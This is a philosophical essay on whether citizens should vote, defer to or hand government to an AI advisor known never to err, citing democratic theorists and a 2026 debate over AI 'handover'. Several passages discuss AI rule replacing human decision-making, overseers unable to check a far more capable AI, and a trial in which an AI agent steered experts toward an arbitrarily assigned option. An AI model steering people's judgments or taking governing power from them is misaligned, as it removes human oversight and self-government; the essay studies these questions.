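# Democratic intuitions when an AI advisor is known to be infallible

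## What does it mean for an AI advisor to be known never to err?

The infallible advisor is a thought experiment in democratic theory, the branch of political philosophy about why and how people should govern themselves. An AI advises a democracy on public policy, its advice is always right, and everybody knows this. The citizens still have to decide whether to listen and then vote as they please, make a habit of following the advice, or give up voting and let the AI govern. Many people feel that giving up the vote would be a loss even if every law turned out better, and some feel the same about habitually following the advice. The purpose of the thought experiment is to find out what that loss consists of and whether it is real.

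If an AI advisor were always right, the usual objections to government by machine would lapse. They are good objections, but the people who raise them usually have in mind a machine that makes mistakes. Its training data may be biased, somebody may hack it, or its owners may use it for their own ends. Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, makes a similar observation in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). He writes that most discussions of AI in decision-making concern machines that err, and that the "harder case" is a machine whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own. The infallible advisor is the extreme version of that case. Since we stipulate that nobody doubts its advice, any remaining reluctance cannot be a fear of mistakes.

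Stipulating that an AI advisor never errs helps distinguish two kinds of value that democracy may have. Democracy has instrumental value because of its results, such as governments that tend to respect rights and settle conflicts peacefully. It has intrinsic (or "non-instrumental") value if it is worth having apart from its results. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* tests both with the "algocrat", a machine similar to the infallible advisor. The algocrat has read everything that humanity has digitized and knows what citizens want, but it rules by its own judgment of justice and the common good and is not bound by their wishes. Lechterman concludes that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have a moral obligation to hand political decisions to such a machine, once engineers had fixed its faults. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to hold that democracy has some intrinsic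 value and explain what it is.

### From Plato to November 2026

The idea that those who know best how to govern should rule is now called epistocracy. Plato gave the classic argument for it in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC. He compared a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none has studied navigation, and who dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. He proposed rule by philosophers, who would train until the age of fifty and own no private property, so that neither ignorance nor greed could spoil their judgment. Unlike Plato's sailors, citizens with an advisor known to be infallible all recognize that it knows best, but they still have to decide whether to let it govern.

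AI companies were publicly arguing about a version of this question by November 2026. On the 25th, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at other companies were resisting a view common inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that humanity should cede some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had publicly opposed handover, the proposal that humanity give governing power to a trusted AI. Mills's sources, unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, attributed the view to some Anthropic employees. She also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI but foresaw many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse. Amodei replied the same day.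 In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering free will, and saying that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He likened the question to old arguments about autocracy and distinguished governing a society from completing a task such as driving a car. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, adds that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Sam Altman of OpenAI had used about handover earlier that month. Axios stood by its report. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the report's framing uncharitable and Amodei's reply consistent with his public record, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans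 to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the reply did not address his earlier remarks.

Hardly anyone in that exchange was supposing a machine that cannot err, so it is hard to tell how much of the resistance to handover is plain distrust. Amodei's remark about staying in charge while deciding worse is an exception. It reads most naturally as a claim that self-government has intrinsic value, enough to justify accepting some bad decisions. That leaves open how many bad decisions are acceptable and how bad they can be, since efficiency is much easier to give up than lives.

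Opinion surveys have the same problem. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans, more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Respondents may say yes because they are disgusted with politicians, or no because the software seems unreliable, and neither answer is much evidence about the worth of voting.

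### How much does the advisor get right?

Suppose a country has a fixed sum to spend on health. The advisor recommends one budget, but voters left to themselves would choose another. The advisor's budget would save 10,000 more lives a year, and no other difference between the budgets makes up for that. What must the advisor be right about for this description to hold? There are three possible answers, and it matters a great deal which one a writer has in mind.

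An advisor might be infallible only about facts and causes. It could then forecast exactly how many people would live longer under each health budget, how many would wait in pain for an operation, and how far rural patients would have to travel. It could not tell anyone which of these results was better. A voter could accept every forecast and still prefer a budget that relieved more pain to one that lengthened more lives, without contradicting the advisor.

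An advisor might also be infallible about outcomes, judged apart from how the decision is made. Such an advisor correctly weighs the lives against the pain and the travel, and takes account of who gets what. It correctly ranks any two policies, such as two budgets, as long as the method of decision is the same for both. Its advice doesn't cover the worth of the method or anything that changes with it, including whether people govern themselves and how doing so affects their character. John Stuart Mill had this effect on character in mind when he argued that even a good despot would be bad for a people.

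Finally, an advisor might be infallible about everything that matters, including the value of citizens' own decisions. This is the least useful version of the thought experiment. People should follow the advisor's recommendation, whether it was to hand over government or to keep voting and make their own mistakes. The philosophical question would have an answer, but only the advisor could supply it, so anyone who described its recommendation would be writing in the conclusion they already favored.

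It makes sense, then, to reserve the term *infallible advisor* for an AI whose policy advice is always correct about facts and about outcomes judged apart from how the decision is made, and which the public knows to be so. This leaves a definite question open, and a little notation shows which. Write O for the value of a policy's outcomes and P for the intrinsic value of the arrangement by which a society settles on it. The outcome loss is how much worse results are when citizens depart from the advice:

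outcome loss = O(advised policy) − O(chosen policy)

If citizens use a free vote to choose their own health budget, that is better on the whole than letting the machine rule only if

P(free vote) − P(AI rule) > outcome loss

The advisor knows every O but cannot judge P. In the example the outcome loss is 10,000 lives a year, so the difference in P has to be worth more than that. The notation assumes that the two kinds of value add up, which one could dispute. Perhaps a law is better for having come from the people who live under it, as a gift is better for having been chosen by the giver. In that case part of the outcome's worth depends on the procedure. That part belongs under P, outside the advisor's competence, so the question remains the same.

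### What everyone has to know

The stipulation is that the advisor never errs and that people know this. It has to be common knowledge in the sense used by philosophers and game theorists, meaning that every citizen knows the advisor is infallible, every citizen knows that every other citizen knows it, and so on.

The advisor's infallibility has to be common knowledge, not just something each citizen privately believes. Suppose each citizen is sure of the advisor but wrongly believes that her neighbors have doubts. She might then vote against the advised health budget for their sake, because enacting it would seem to impose a disputed advisor's plan on people who have no reason to trust it. That would be a decent reason, but it would come from her mistake about her neighbors and have nothing to do with the intrinsic value of democracy. If the infallibility is common knowledge, she no longer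 has this reason, and no one who loses the vote can sincerely complain that the majority risked their health by trusting an unproven machine.

The infallible advisor has passed a test that satisfies everybody, and everybody knows that it has. Writers on handing control to AI have described conditions close to this one. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people first "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned, meaning roughly that its aims are the ones they would want it to have. Teslo asks how anyone could ever determine that. It is also unclear who has to be satisfied. A few hundred engineers could be satisfied, and rightly, while the rest of the population had only the engineers' word for it.

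Citizens can know that advice is right without understanding why. For example, they can know that the recommended budget would save 10,000 more lives without being able to follow the epidemiology or the ethics behind the ranking. The advisor may well publish its reasons, but assuming that it is known never to err doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them.

Common knowledge also changes what it means to vote against the advice. In an ordinary election, people who disagree about a health budget mostly disagree about what it will do or whether that would be good. Here no one can honestly disagree about either. Voters might still choose the worse budget, knowing what would be lost. Some might be attached to a local hospital that the better budget would close. Others might have an illness on which the worse one spends more, since a policy that is best for the whole country need not be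 best for each person in it. And some might want to make the decision themselves.

### Four ways to use the advice

A country with an infallible advisor could arrange its politics in many ways. Four of them are enough to separate the intuitions at stake.

| Arrangement | How the health budget becomes law | Do citizens vote? | Lives lost each year compared with the advised budget |
|---|---|---|---|
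| Free vote | The advisor publishes its advice and citizens vote as they judge best | Yes | 10,000 if they choose their own budget |
| Habitual adoption | Citizens vote, and always vote for what the advisor recommends | Yes | None |
| Default with veto | The advised budget becomes law unless citizens vote it down | Only to reject it | None, or 10,000 if they reject it for their own |
| AI rule | The AI's decision is law | No | None |

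Comparing habitual adoption with AI rule is especially useful because both produce the same laws and save the same people year after year. Someone who would accept habitual adoption but not AI rule therefore cannot be objecting to the laws themselves. The difference is that citizens could vote otherwise next time under habitual adoption but not under AI rule. Someone who dislikes both equally must be worried about something else, perhaps that citizens who always vote as the AI advises are no longer deciding much.

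A default with veto leaves the people the last word, but it shifts the effort from supporters of the advised budget to its opponents. Supporters, who would have to win a majority in a free vote, can stay at home, while opponents must organize. Smith warns of institutions that demand a justification only from those who depart from a recommendation, because repeated deference, even when reasonable each time, may weaken the capacity to judge. His warning concerns officials and professionals over a career, but a standing default would put a whole electorate in a similar position.

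Smith also distinguishes a person who decides his own affairs from an official who decides for others. A person deciding for himself may weigh how much he values taking part, but an official may not, because the people affected have a claim to a decision from someone who must answer for it. Voters fit neither description neatly. The health service is theirs, but most of the 10,000 people who would die under the worse budget are strangers to any given voter, and some of them will have voted for the better budget. Unlike a man who refuses good medical advice in order to run his own life, an electorate that refuses good advice for the same reason imposes much of the harm on people who never agreed to it.

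### Do political questions have right answers?

All of this assumes that there is something for the advisor to be right about. Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, denies this, at least for the part of politics that is properly political. He argues that algorithms suit problems that are already defined and can be quantified, while in politics people disagree about the goals and even about what the problem is. More data will not help, in his view, because "politics appears when we know everything that can be known" and it is still not clear what to do. Somebody then has to decide, and more than one decision would be reasonable. He thinks this limit holds however far the technology develops.

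Part of the argument rests on an outdated picture of AI. Innerarity describes machines that apply if-then rules in a binary logic and cannot cope with ambiguity or context, but AI can now handle questions without a clear-cut answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in causal inference analyzed data with an AI agent and made a policy recommendation. The analysis involved judgment calls, each with two defensible options, and the agent argued for one option well enough that the specialists usually chose it.

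The claim about politics itself is stronger, because it does not depend on what machines can do. If two budgets are equally good, or differ in ways that no common measure can compare, then no advisor can truthfully rank one above the other. An advisor that never errs would report that, on the evidence and the values involved, neither budget is better. A free vote on such a question has no outcome loss, so it poses no challenge to democracy. If Innerarity is partly right, the thought experiment covers less of politics, namely the questions on which one answer really is better. The health budget is meant to be one of them. Reasonable people differ on how large a share of politics these questions make up, but a sceptic would need a rather extreme view to deny that saving 10,000 lives a year, with nothing to set against them, makes one budget better than another.

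A more thorough sceptic might say that no value judgment is correct, so an advisor could be infallible only about facts and causes. But most voters want a health service to save lives, and even this advisor could tell them that their preferred budget would save 10,000 fewer lives than another at the same cost. They would still face an outcome loss, measured by their own aims instead of by a true ranking of outcomes.

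Questions without a right answer make habitual adoption a problem, because people used to agreeing with the advisor may keep agreeing on matters beyond its knowledge. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, a coin flip decided which option the agent favored, and the participants did not know that it had been assigned a side. They chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and afterwards more than half of them rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An infallible advisor would have to say plainly when it had no preference, and citizens would have to get used to hearing it say so.

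Innerarity makes two further claims about why democracy is justified, and an infallible advisor undermines only the first. He writes that democracy exists because people do not know what needs to be done. With the advisor, they do know what needs to be done about the health budget, so that reason no longer applies there. He also writes that a democracy owes its ultimate legitimacy to popular authorization, not to the goodness of its decisions. Good advice cannot supply that authorization, so this kind of argument still holds when the results are no longer in doubt.

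## Which arguments for democracy lose their force when the advisor cannot err?

Philosophers give many reasons for democracy besides popular authorization. Several of them rely on a chance that the rulers are wrong or a reasonable doubt about whether they are right, and an infallible advisor removes both. These include some arguments that seem to have nothing to do with results.

### Better laws and the correction of mistakes

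The argument that democracy makes better laws fails if the advisor cannot err. Its most ambitious version uses the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If voters choose between two options, judge independently and are each more likely than not to pick the better one, the probability that the majority picks it approaches 1 as the electorate grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority in an electorate of 1,001 is right about 99.9% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters almost never meet these conditions. Even if they did, the electorate could at best come close to the advisor's perfect accuracy.

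A more modest argument starts from what people know about their own lives. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* drops the old claim that each person is the best judge of her own interests and argues only that people should take part in deliberation about those interests. That is sensible advice for a health planner who has never met a rural patient, and even an infallible advisor may need to talk to rural patients. But a government can consult people about their needs without giving them a vote.

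Democracies also have ways of finding and correcting mistakes. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses central banks to show how this works when experts hold power. A central bank publishes its minutes and explains itself to the legislature, and its leaders may not be reappointed. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Rost argues that with an AI far more capable than its overseers, these checks would all weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's performance independently. That is a serious reason not to give power to a real AI, but an infallible one makes no mistakes for overseers to find. Citizens who voted down its health budget could not improve the outcome and might well make it worse.

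If voting makes people wiser or more public-spirited, that is still a reason to let them vote, because the effect of self-government on citizens' character is outside the advisor's competence.

Rousseau's argument for democracy is based on freedom, but it may also lose its force when the advisor cannot err. He held that citizens who obey the general will, roughly what each of them wants as a member of the community, obey only themselves. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, points out that a majority can be mistaken about the general will, so in Rousseau's theory voting is only the most reliable way to discover it. In principle, a "knowing oracle" could discover it instead and leave everyone just as free. If the general will is for whatever outcome is best for the community, the infallible advisor is that oracle, and Rousseau's case for voting is instrumental.

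### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority*, the best-known modern reply to epistocracy, Estlund (2008) accepts that political decisions can be right or wrong and that a minority of citizens are better at telling which. He denies that this gives the minority any right to rule, and calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but she is entitled to perform it mainly because the patient consents. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund argues that expertise alone cannot supply it.

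His reason is the principle that nobody may coerce other people without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. A point of view is qualified if its objections count. Many people who are simply mistaken have qualified points of view, but a racist who wants to rule other races does not. Even if the pope has a "pipeline to God's will", the state may not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, because atheism is a qualified point of view whether or not it is true.

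The same principle rules out government by the wise, since people can reasonably disagree about who the wise are. John Stuart Mill, for example, wanted to give educated people extra votes. Estlund's "demographic objection" to this, as Mulligan explains it in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, is that educated people might share biases, perhaps those of their class or race, that cancel out the benefits of their education. Estlund only has to show that someone could reasonably suspect this, not that it is true. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe disagreement about who is wiser and the suspicion of hidden bias as the two standard objections to epistocracy.

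Neither objection applies to an advisor whose infallibility is common knowledge. Estlund (2009) briefly restates his argument in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* and traces the problem to what the people under the experts believe: "you don't believe that they are experts." People do believe that the infallible advisor is an expert. They also cannot suspect it of hidden bias, because biased advice would sometimes be wrong. Similarly, in the example of the pope, if everybody knew that he had a pipeline to God's will, no atheists would be left to object. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, also concludes that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI, and he bases his own objection on a people's need for moral achievements.

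Once the advisor is known to be infallible, Estlund's principle becomes a problem for democracy. Mulligan thinks it always was, since one can reasonably suspect ordinary voters of bias too, and Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, argues that the reasoning behind the demographic objection generalizes. Estlund replies that equal votes need less justification than unequal ones, because they do not place some citizens permanently under the rule of others. That is a good answer when the alternative is extra votes for graduates, but it does not answer a patient who will die under the voters' health budget and can point to an alternative that everyone knows to be better. Her objection is surely a qualified one. Estlund defends democracy as the most reliable procedure among those that all qualified points of view can accept. If nobody can reasonably doubt the advisor, the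 most reliable procedure of that kind may be AI rule.

Estlund's account of authority leads in the same direction. He argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, the authority binds people as though they had consented. His example is a society without courts, whose members would act wrongly if they refused to consent to a decent jury system. If that refusal would be wrong, it is hard to see why it would not also be wrong to refuse consent to a system that everyone knows would save 10,000 lives a year.

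Inferring authority from expertise is still a fallacy when the expert is infallible. The advisor could save the same lives under habitual adoption, without having authority over anyone. Steingrüber and Baum write that people who were certain of what they ought to do could use that certainty to justify coercion, and that democratic procedures fill the gap left by uncertainty. Citizens with an infallible advisor are certain about the budget, but not about who should decide budgets. One of them could agree that the advised budget is best and still object to AI rule because she wants the people to decide. Her view is neither crazy nor vicious, so it presumably counts as qualified.

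But the patient's objection to majority rule counts too. If each objection is decisive, no government may coerce anyone, and Mulligan holds that an argument with that result must be unsound. Estlund considers cases in which a refusal is decisive even without a good reason, such as refusing sex. If government were like that, one citizen's refusal would rule out AI rule, but a single vote against any law would also rule out that law. Choosing between the two objections requires knowing how much it matters that citizens decide for themselves. Estlund's principle cannot settle that, so it gives democracy no independent support here.

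### Equality when nobody has a vote

Other philosophers defend democracy as part of relational equality, a condition in which no member of society stands above or below another. Kolodny (2023), in *The Pecking Order*, argues that people have claims against being made anyone's inferior, and that these claims explain much of what we want from politics. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, a critical discussion of that book, explains how these claims apply to the state. The state has enormous power over everyone in it, and for Kolodny it "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Anyone subject to it can therefore complain of standing below the people who make its decisions. Equal influence answers this complaint because, if I have as much opportunity as anyone else to influence a decision, I can't point to anyone as my superior because of it.

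Unequal votes bring the complaint back. If graduates had two votes each, they would obey the same laws as everyone else but have more power over other citizens than those citizens had over them. Estlund calls the democratic alternative "symmetrical subjection", meaning that if one person has a legal power over another, the other has the same power over them. In his view, citizens of a democracy are still subject to one another, but all in the same way.

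Lechterman notes that AI rule seems to meet this standard. His algocrat "would not live among us as a member of human society", and it would claim none of the privileges that dictators and plutocrats enjoy. No citizen would have legislative power over another. This fits well with Kolodny's theory that only individual human beings can be superiors. He thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body such as the state, and it seems just as odd to rank her below a computer system.

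AI rule might serve this kind of equality better than elections do. For Kolodny, two voters have equal influence if their votes would be equally likely to decide the outcome, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. He admits that a minority can lose every election and still have equal influence in this sense. Its members might reasonably prefer a ruler that belongs to no party.

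An obvious reply is that being equally powerless is a poor kind of equality. Estlund makes a similar point in *Democratic Authority* when he imagines settling political questions by flipping a coin. The procedure is perfectly fair, he writes: "All have an equal chance, since no one has any." He thinks it is impossible to accept, which shows that democracy must involve more than fairness. One fault of the coin is that it may pick the worse law, which the infallible advisor would never do. But rule by the advisor is still unsatisfying in some way, as it would be for passengers to have equal control over a ship that steered itself. The passengers would be equal, but they would lack control. The reply is therefore a good reason to think equality is only part of the value of a vote, but it does not show that AI rule makes anyone inferior.

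A relational egalitarian could answer that equals are people who govern together, so people without power cannot be equals in the relevant sense. This makes self-government part of the definition of equality. We would then need a reason other than equality to explain why self-government matters.

AI rule would take very little power from each voter but all the power that voters hold together. This loss is easy to miss when comparing one citizen with another. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, argues that the vast majority of people already have no real political power and could live with more agency under a benevolent ruler. This is roughly true of individuals, since one vote among thirty million almost never decides anything, but it is false of the electorate, which can remove a government.

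### Who runs the machine?

Lechterman's argument works only if there is no human superior behind the machine. But somebody has to keep the computers running, decide which questions to put to them and send the police to enforce the answers. The stipulation that the advisor cannot err excludes an operator who falsifies its advice, but an operator could still switch the system off or never ask it about a subject such as prisons.

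Ties are also a problem, because someone or something has to choose between equally good budgets. Under AI rule the operator might choose, and would then have a power over everyone else that nobody else has, which is what relational egalitarians object to. A lottery could break the ties, but control of the off switch is a harder problem. If a few people control it, they are everyone else's superiors, and if all citizens share control equally, they have something very like a vote. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and safeguards against AI monopolization, and the operator's position is a good reason for the safeguards even when the AI's judgment is perfect. So relational equality remains a strong argument against AI rule with a privileged operator, though it gives little reason to object to AI rule without one.

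### Can citizens see that the AI treats them as equals?

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognize. He values equal power over political decisions because it is a public acknowledgment that everyone's interests count equally. Rost argues that a vastly more capable AI would make Christiano's condition hard to meet, because citizens might be unable to tell whether it was treating them as equals, even if it was. Access to the AI's reasoning might not help, because it might be impossible for any human mind to follow. Rost distinguishes this problem from secrecy, as when a company doesn't let people see its software.

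But citizens can know that an infallible advisor is right, including about who gets what, without following its reasoning. A rural patient whose hospital is closing may be unable to reconstruct the decision, but she knows that it gave her interests their proper weight. Rost worries that citizens lack evidence of this, but they have it if they know the advisor is infallible.

If democracy's value lies in publicly assuring citizens that everyone's interests count equally, a citizen has more of that assurance under AI rule. She may know only in general that the AI gives her interests equal weight, whereas in an election she can watch her ballot go into the same box as everyone else's. But the ballot shows only that her judgment counts for as much as her neighbor's, and the majority may have given no thought to her interests. She may still feel insulted at losing a voice, but at least AI rule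 does not treat her as less competent than her neighbors.

### Can a master who never does wrong dominate?

Non-domination is harder to deal with, because republican philosophers designed the idea to cover rulers who behave well. In the tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because she can do what she likes only if he lets her. For Pettit, an agent dominates a person if it has the power to interfere more or less at will in choices that are basic to her life, even if it never does so. His example is Torvald and Nora's marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give the husband power over his wife. If Nora's only problem were that she ranked below Torvald, he could solve it by being entirely good-willed and perhaps regretting his power, but Pettit thinks she would still be dominated. He also holds that collective and artificial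 agents can dominate people, so the objection can apply to an AI even though it is not a member of society.

There is a good case that an infallible AI that ruled by decree would not dominate its citizens. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald has the power to turn on his wife Nora at any time. An AI that is incapable of adopting a wrong policy has no such power over anyone. Kolodny accuses republicans of worrying about a merely imaginary world in which the master behaves badly. Pettit replies that the master's power is a fact about the actual world, but this reply doesn't apply to an AI that cannot mistreat anyone, because it lacks that power in the actual world too.

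The AI would also do well on two tests that Pettit uses. His "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere. Citizens would have no reason to flatter the AI, because it would make the right decision either way. His "tough-luck test" is whether people who lose out from a public decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, have good reason to put it down to bad luck instead of ill will, as they always would under an infallible AI.

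The case for saying yes begins with Pettit's definition of arbitrary power as unchecked power, whether or not its holder uses it well. Under AI rule, the AI makes laws that carry penalties, and citizens cannot stop it. Pettit proposed the tough-luck test for systems in which citizens share control of the government, so a ruler that passes it without any popular control has not given citizens what he thinks they need. Rost draws the natural conclusion that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates people who cannot effectively contest its decisions.

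Part of the disagreement is about what "cannot" means. The stipulation guarantees that the AI never errs but leaves open whether it could. If it could but never will, it is like a Torvald who never does wrong, and Pettit's complaint applies in full, because he holds that being under another's power is objectionable however unlikely its use. If the AI could not do wrong, most of what is bad about Nora's position disappears, because the citizens don't have to watch its moods or wonder how long its kindness will last, as she does with Torvald.

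The remaining objection is that people live under laws they cannot change. One can still raise it when every change would make the outcome worse, but it now rests on the belief that people ought to control their own laws rather than on the danger of being in someone's power. So the argument from non-domination keeps its force only for those who already value that control for its own sake.

Even they might accept some limit. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund compares the right against unequal rule with the right against paternalism, which no longer holds when a person, usually a child in such examples, is incompetent enough and someone else would do much better. A competent adult may refuse a wiser person's help with her own affairs. One could say the same for a competent electorate, but Estlund points out that voters exercise power over other people, which makes their claim to be left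 alone weaker.

### Is a veto enough?

A default with veto seems to solve the problem of domination, since a majority can stop any law it dislikes, but the veto has to be binding. Rost describes a European Union procedure that lets national parliaments object to draft laws. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to take collective action. The European Commission withdrew it, though the rules allowed the Commission to keep it. If an AI could reconsider after losing a vote and then enact the same budget, citizens would have a right to complain but no veto.

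They also have to be able to use it. Pettit thinks a people can control its government without being a single agent with plans of its own, as long as there are established procedures and everyone can expect others to play their part. He compares them to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road. A regular ballot on each year's budget would give opponents such a procedure. Having to collect a million signatures in a month first would leave them with much less control.

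However, a binding veto also gives citizens power over one another. The 10,000 people whom the advised budget would save each year are safe under AI rule, but their lives depend on the other voters under a default with veto. Kolodny, drawing on work by Tom Simpson, argues against Pettit that a people strong enough to check the state would itself dominate individuals. Pettit answers that fixed procedures such as elections don't let the people single out a particular person. This is less reassuring when the vote is about a health budget, since voters can cause patients' deaths without singling anyone out.

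Someone who mainly wants to be safe from other people's unchecked power therefore has a reason to prefer AI rule, provided that no operator has such power either. Those who would still choose the veto must want something more than protection, presumably for the law to depend on what citizens decide.

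## Are citizens still the authors of laws they adopt on unerring advice?

If citizens decide what the law is, they are in some sense its authors. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl argue that this authorship is valuable apart from its results. They test the claim on a case close to AI rule, in which a country considers replacing its legislature with an algorithm, created by a reliable deity, that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. They think that a society as unjust as ours would have weighty reasons to make the change but would still lose something, which they conclude is authorship of its laws. Inequality cannot explain the loss, because everyone would be equally powerless. They doubt that coercion explains it either, since only an agent can coerce people and they do not count an algorithm as one.

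Some philosophers find the case too fantastic to judge. Lovett and Zuehl answer that a rigid constitution is a milder version of it, because people live under rules they can hardly change, written by people now dead. But they acknowledge that Kolodny thinks such a constitution is a problem only if its results are bad, so the intuition needs an argument to support it.

### What it takes to author a law

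The argument starts from private life. People want to choose their own partners and careers, and not just because they expect to choose better than a lottery would. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Lovett and Zuehl call a person who makes such choices the author of her own life. They then extend the idea to politics:

1. It is good for a person, apart from the results, when important parts of her life express her own intentions.
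2. Something expresses her intentions only if they helped to cause it. Her approval is not enough.
3. People can also have joint intentions, and those who share one are joint authors of whatever expresses it.
4. In a democracy, laws can express citizens' joint intentions.
5. Democracy can therefore give citizens a good that a benevolent dictator cannot.

Their argument relies mainly on the idea of a joint intention, which they adapt from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Two people jointly intend to paint a house blue if each aims for them to paint it together, plans to do a part that fits with the other's, and is ready to do it if the other will. Voters can meet the same conditions. Suppose many Democrats in 1932 wanted to create Social Security together, and planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt if enough others might too. If their votes led to the law that Congress passed in 1935, these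 voters were its joint authors.

To author a result, people must cause it, but that is not sufficient. Their intentions must also be authentic, so people whose convictions are the product of manipulation can hardly author anything. They also need several options that they regard as decent and importantly different. A man who must either become an engineer or be shot is hardly the author of his career. A group has an option only if its members can coordinate on it. Lovett and Zuehl deny that the laborers who built the pyramids jointly authored them, because the laborers could not have agreed to build cubes instead. Anyone who started organizing would have faced execution.

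Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, reaches a similar view by asking what was wrong with colonial rule. Much of it was atrocious, but she imagines a reformed colonial government that protects its subjects' basic rights, to which most people would still object. Her explanation is that people are "takers" of their institutions, who benefit from them or suffer under them, but also have an interest in being "makers", who shape a common life together.

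On her account, state coercion threatens people's autonomy. In a passage that Lovett and Zuehl quote from one of her later books, she writes that people can be autonomous under such coercion if it reflects their own judgments about "how, and by whom, they should be governed". Those judgments have to be shared. In an interview, *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, she says that a group shares a political will when its members are jointly committed to a common political enterprise and to the values, procedures and institutions that should structure it. Members can share this will and still disagree about particular laws. She therefore thinks a legitimate state must both represent its people's shared will and meet a standard of basic justice.

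Having a vote does not guarantee that citizens author their laws. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz imagines that the United States decides to end the Navajo Nation's self-government and merge its members into a wider polity. The Navajo can vote in federal elections, but Stilz thinks they would have no reason to regard the decision as binding.

Lovett and Zuehl think citizens need to author what the state does, while Stilz is more concerned with whether they author the institutions through which it acts. This difference is small in an ordinary democracy, but it becomes important if a people might freely choose to be governed by an AI.

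### One vote among millions

One objection is that a single vote almost never decides anything, so it cannot make anyone the author of a law. Lovett and Zuehl reply that a person can help to cause something that would have happened without them. Each vote for a winning candidate is one of many partial causes of the victory.

Critics such as Kolodny object that no citizen controls the government in the way people control whom they marry. Lovett and Zuehl agree, but answer that joint authorship does not require individual control. All four members of a jazz quartet, for example, are authors of the music, even though none of them controls the whole performance.

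A citizen in a country of 300 million has far less individual influence than a member of a quartet, but Lovett and Zuehl deny that authorship is proportional to individual influence. They argue that a citizen needs some influence of her own, as each atom in a thrown brick contributes to breaking the window. Beyond that, her authorship depends on the influence of the intention she shares, and an intention shared by millions can greatly influence policy.

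This reply has the awkward consequence that, if only the influence of the joint intention matters, you seem to lose nothing when the whole country votes on whom you should marry and the majority picks the person you voted for. Lovett and Zuehl respond that you would often be on the losing side, and that even when you won, your authorship would be fragile, because you would have lost it by voting differently. That explains why nobody should put marriages to a vote, but it also means that authorship of laws is always fragile, since a voter who changed her mind about the health budget would usually get the same budget anyway. The replies make a good case that voters are authors, but a much weaker one that being one author among millions is as valuable as choosing one's own spouse.

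### The people who lost the vote

Citizens who voted against a law did not intend it, so it is odd to call them its authors. Lovett and Zuehl accept this, and hold that losers enjoy less self-government than winners and that a minority that always loses enjoys relatively little. But losers usually have some, because they still live under laws that they helped to pass in earlier years. Opponents may also agree on the general shape of a policy. Britons who disagree about whether the National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion can jointly intend that the service exist. They can also intend that a majority settle the amount, though this makes them authors of the procedure and not of the sum.

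A more ambitious hope is to show that proper democracy spares people from being ruled against their will. Estlund calls this the "Holy Grail" of democratic theory and doubts that anyone will find it. He points out that a right to be subject only to one's own will would be a right against democracy, because each citizen is subject mostly to the wills of others. Saying that "the people" rules itself doesn't help, because even if the people were a single agent with its own will, its members would be ruled by a different agent, and the people's self-rule wouldn't show whether any of them was self-governing.

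Lovett and Zuehl can agree with Estlund, since they present authorship as a good that citizens can have more or less of, not as something that makes coercion harmless. His point is a stronger objection to views that do claim this. It also shows an unattractive side of political authorship, which is that it can involve power over other people. Estlund contrasts a vote on street names, which need not give anyone power over anyone else, with a vote on speed limits, which the state enforces. People who vote on street names could enjoy authorship without imposing on anyone. A health budget is more like a speed limit, because the voters who choose it help shape other people's lives as well as their own.

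### Liking a law and making it

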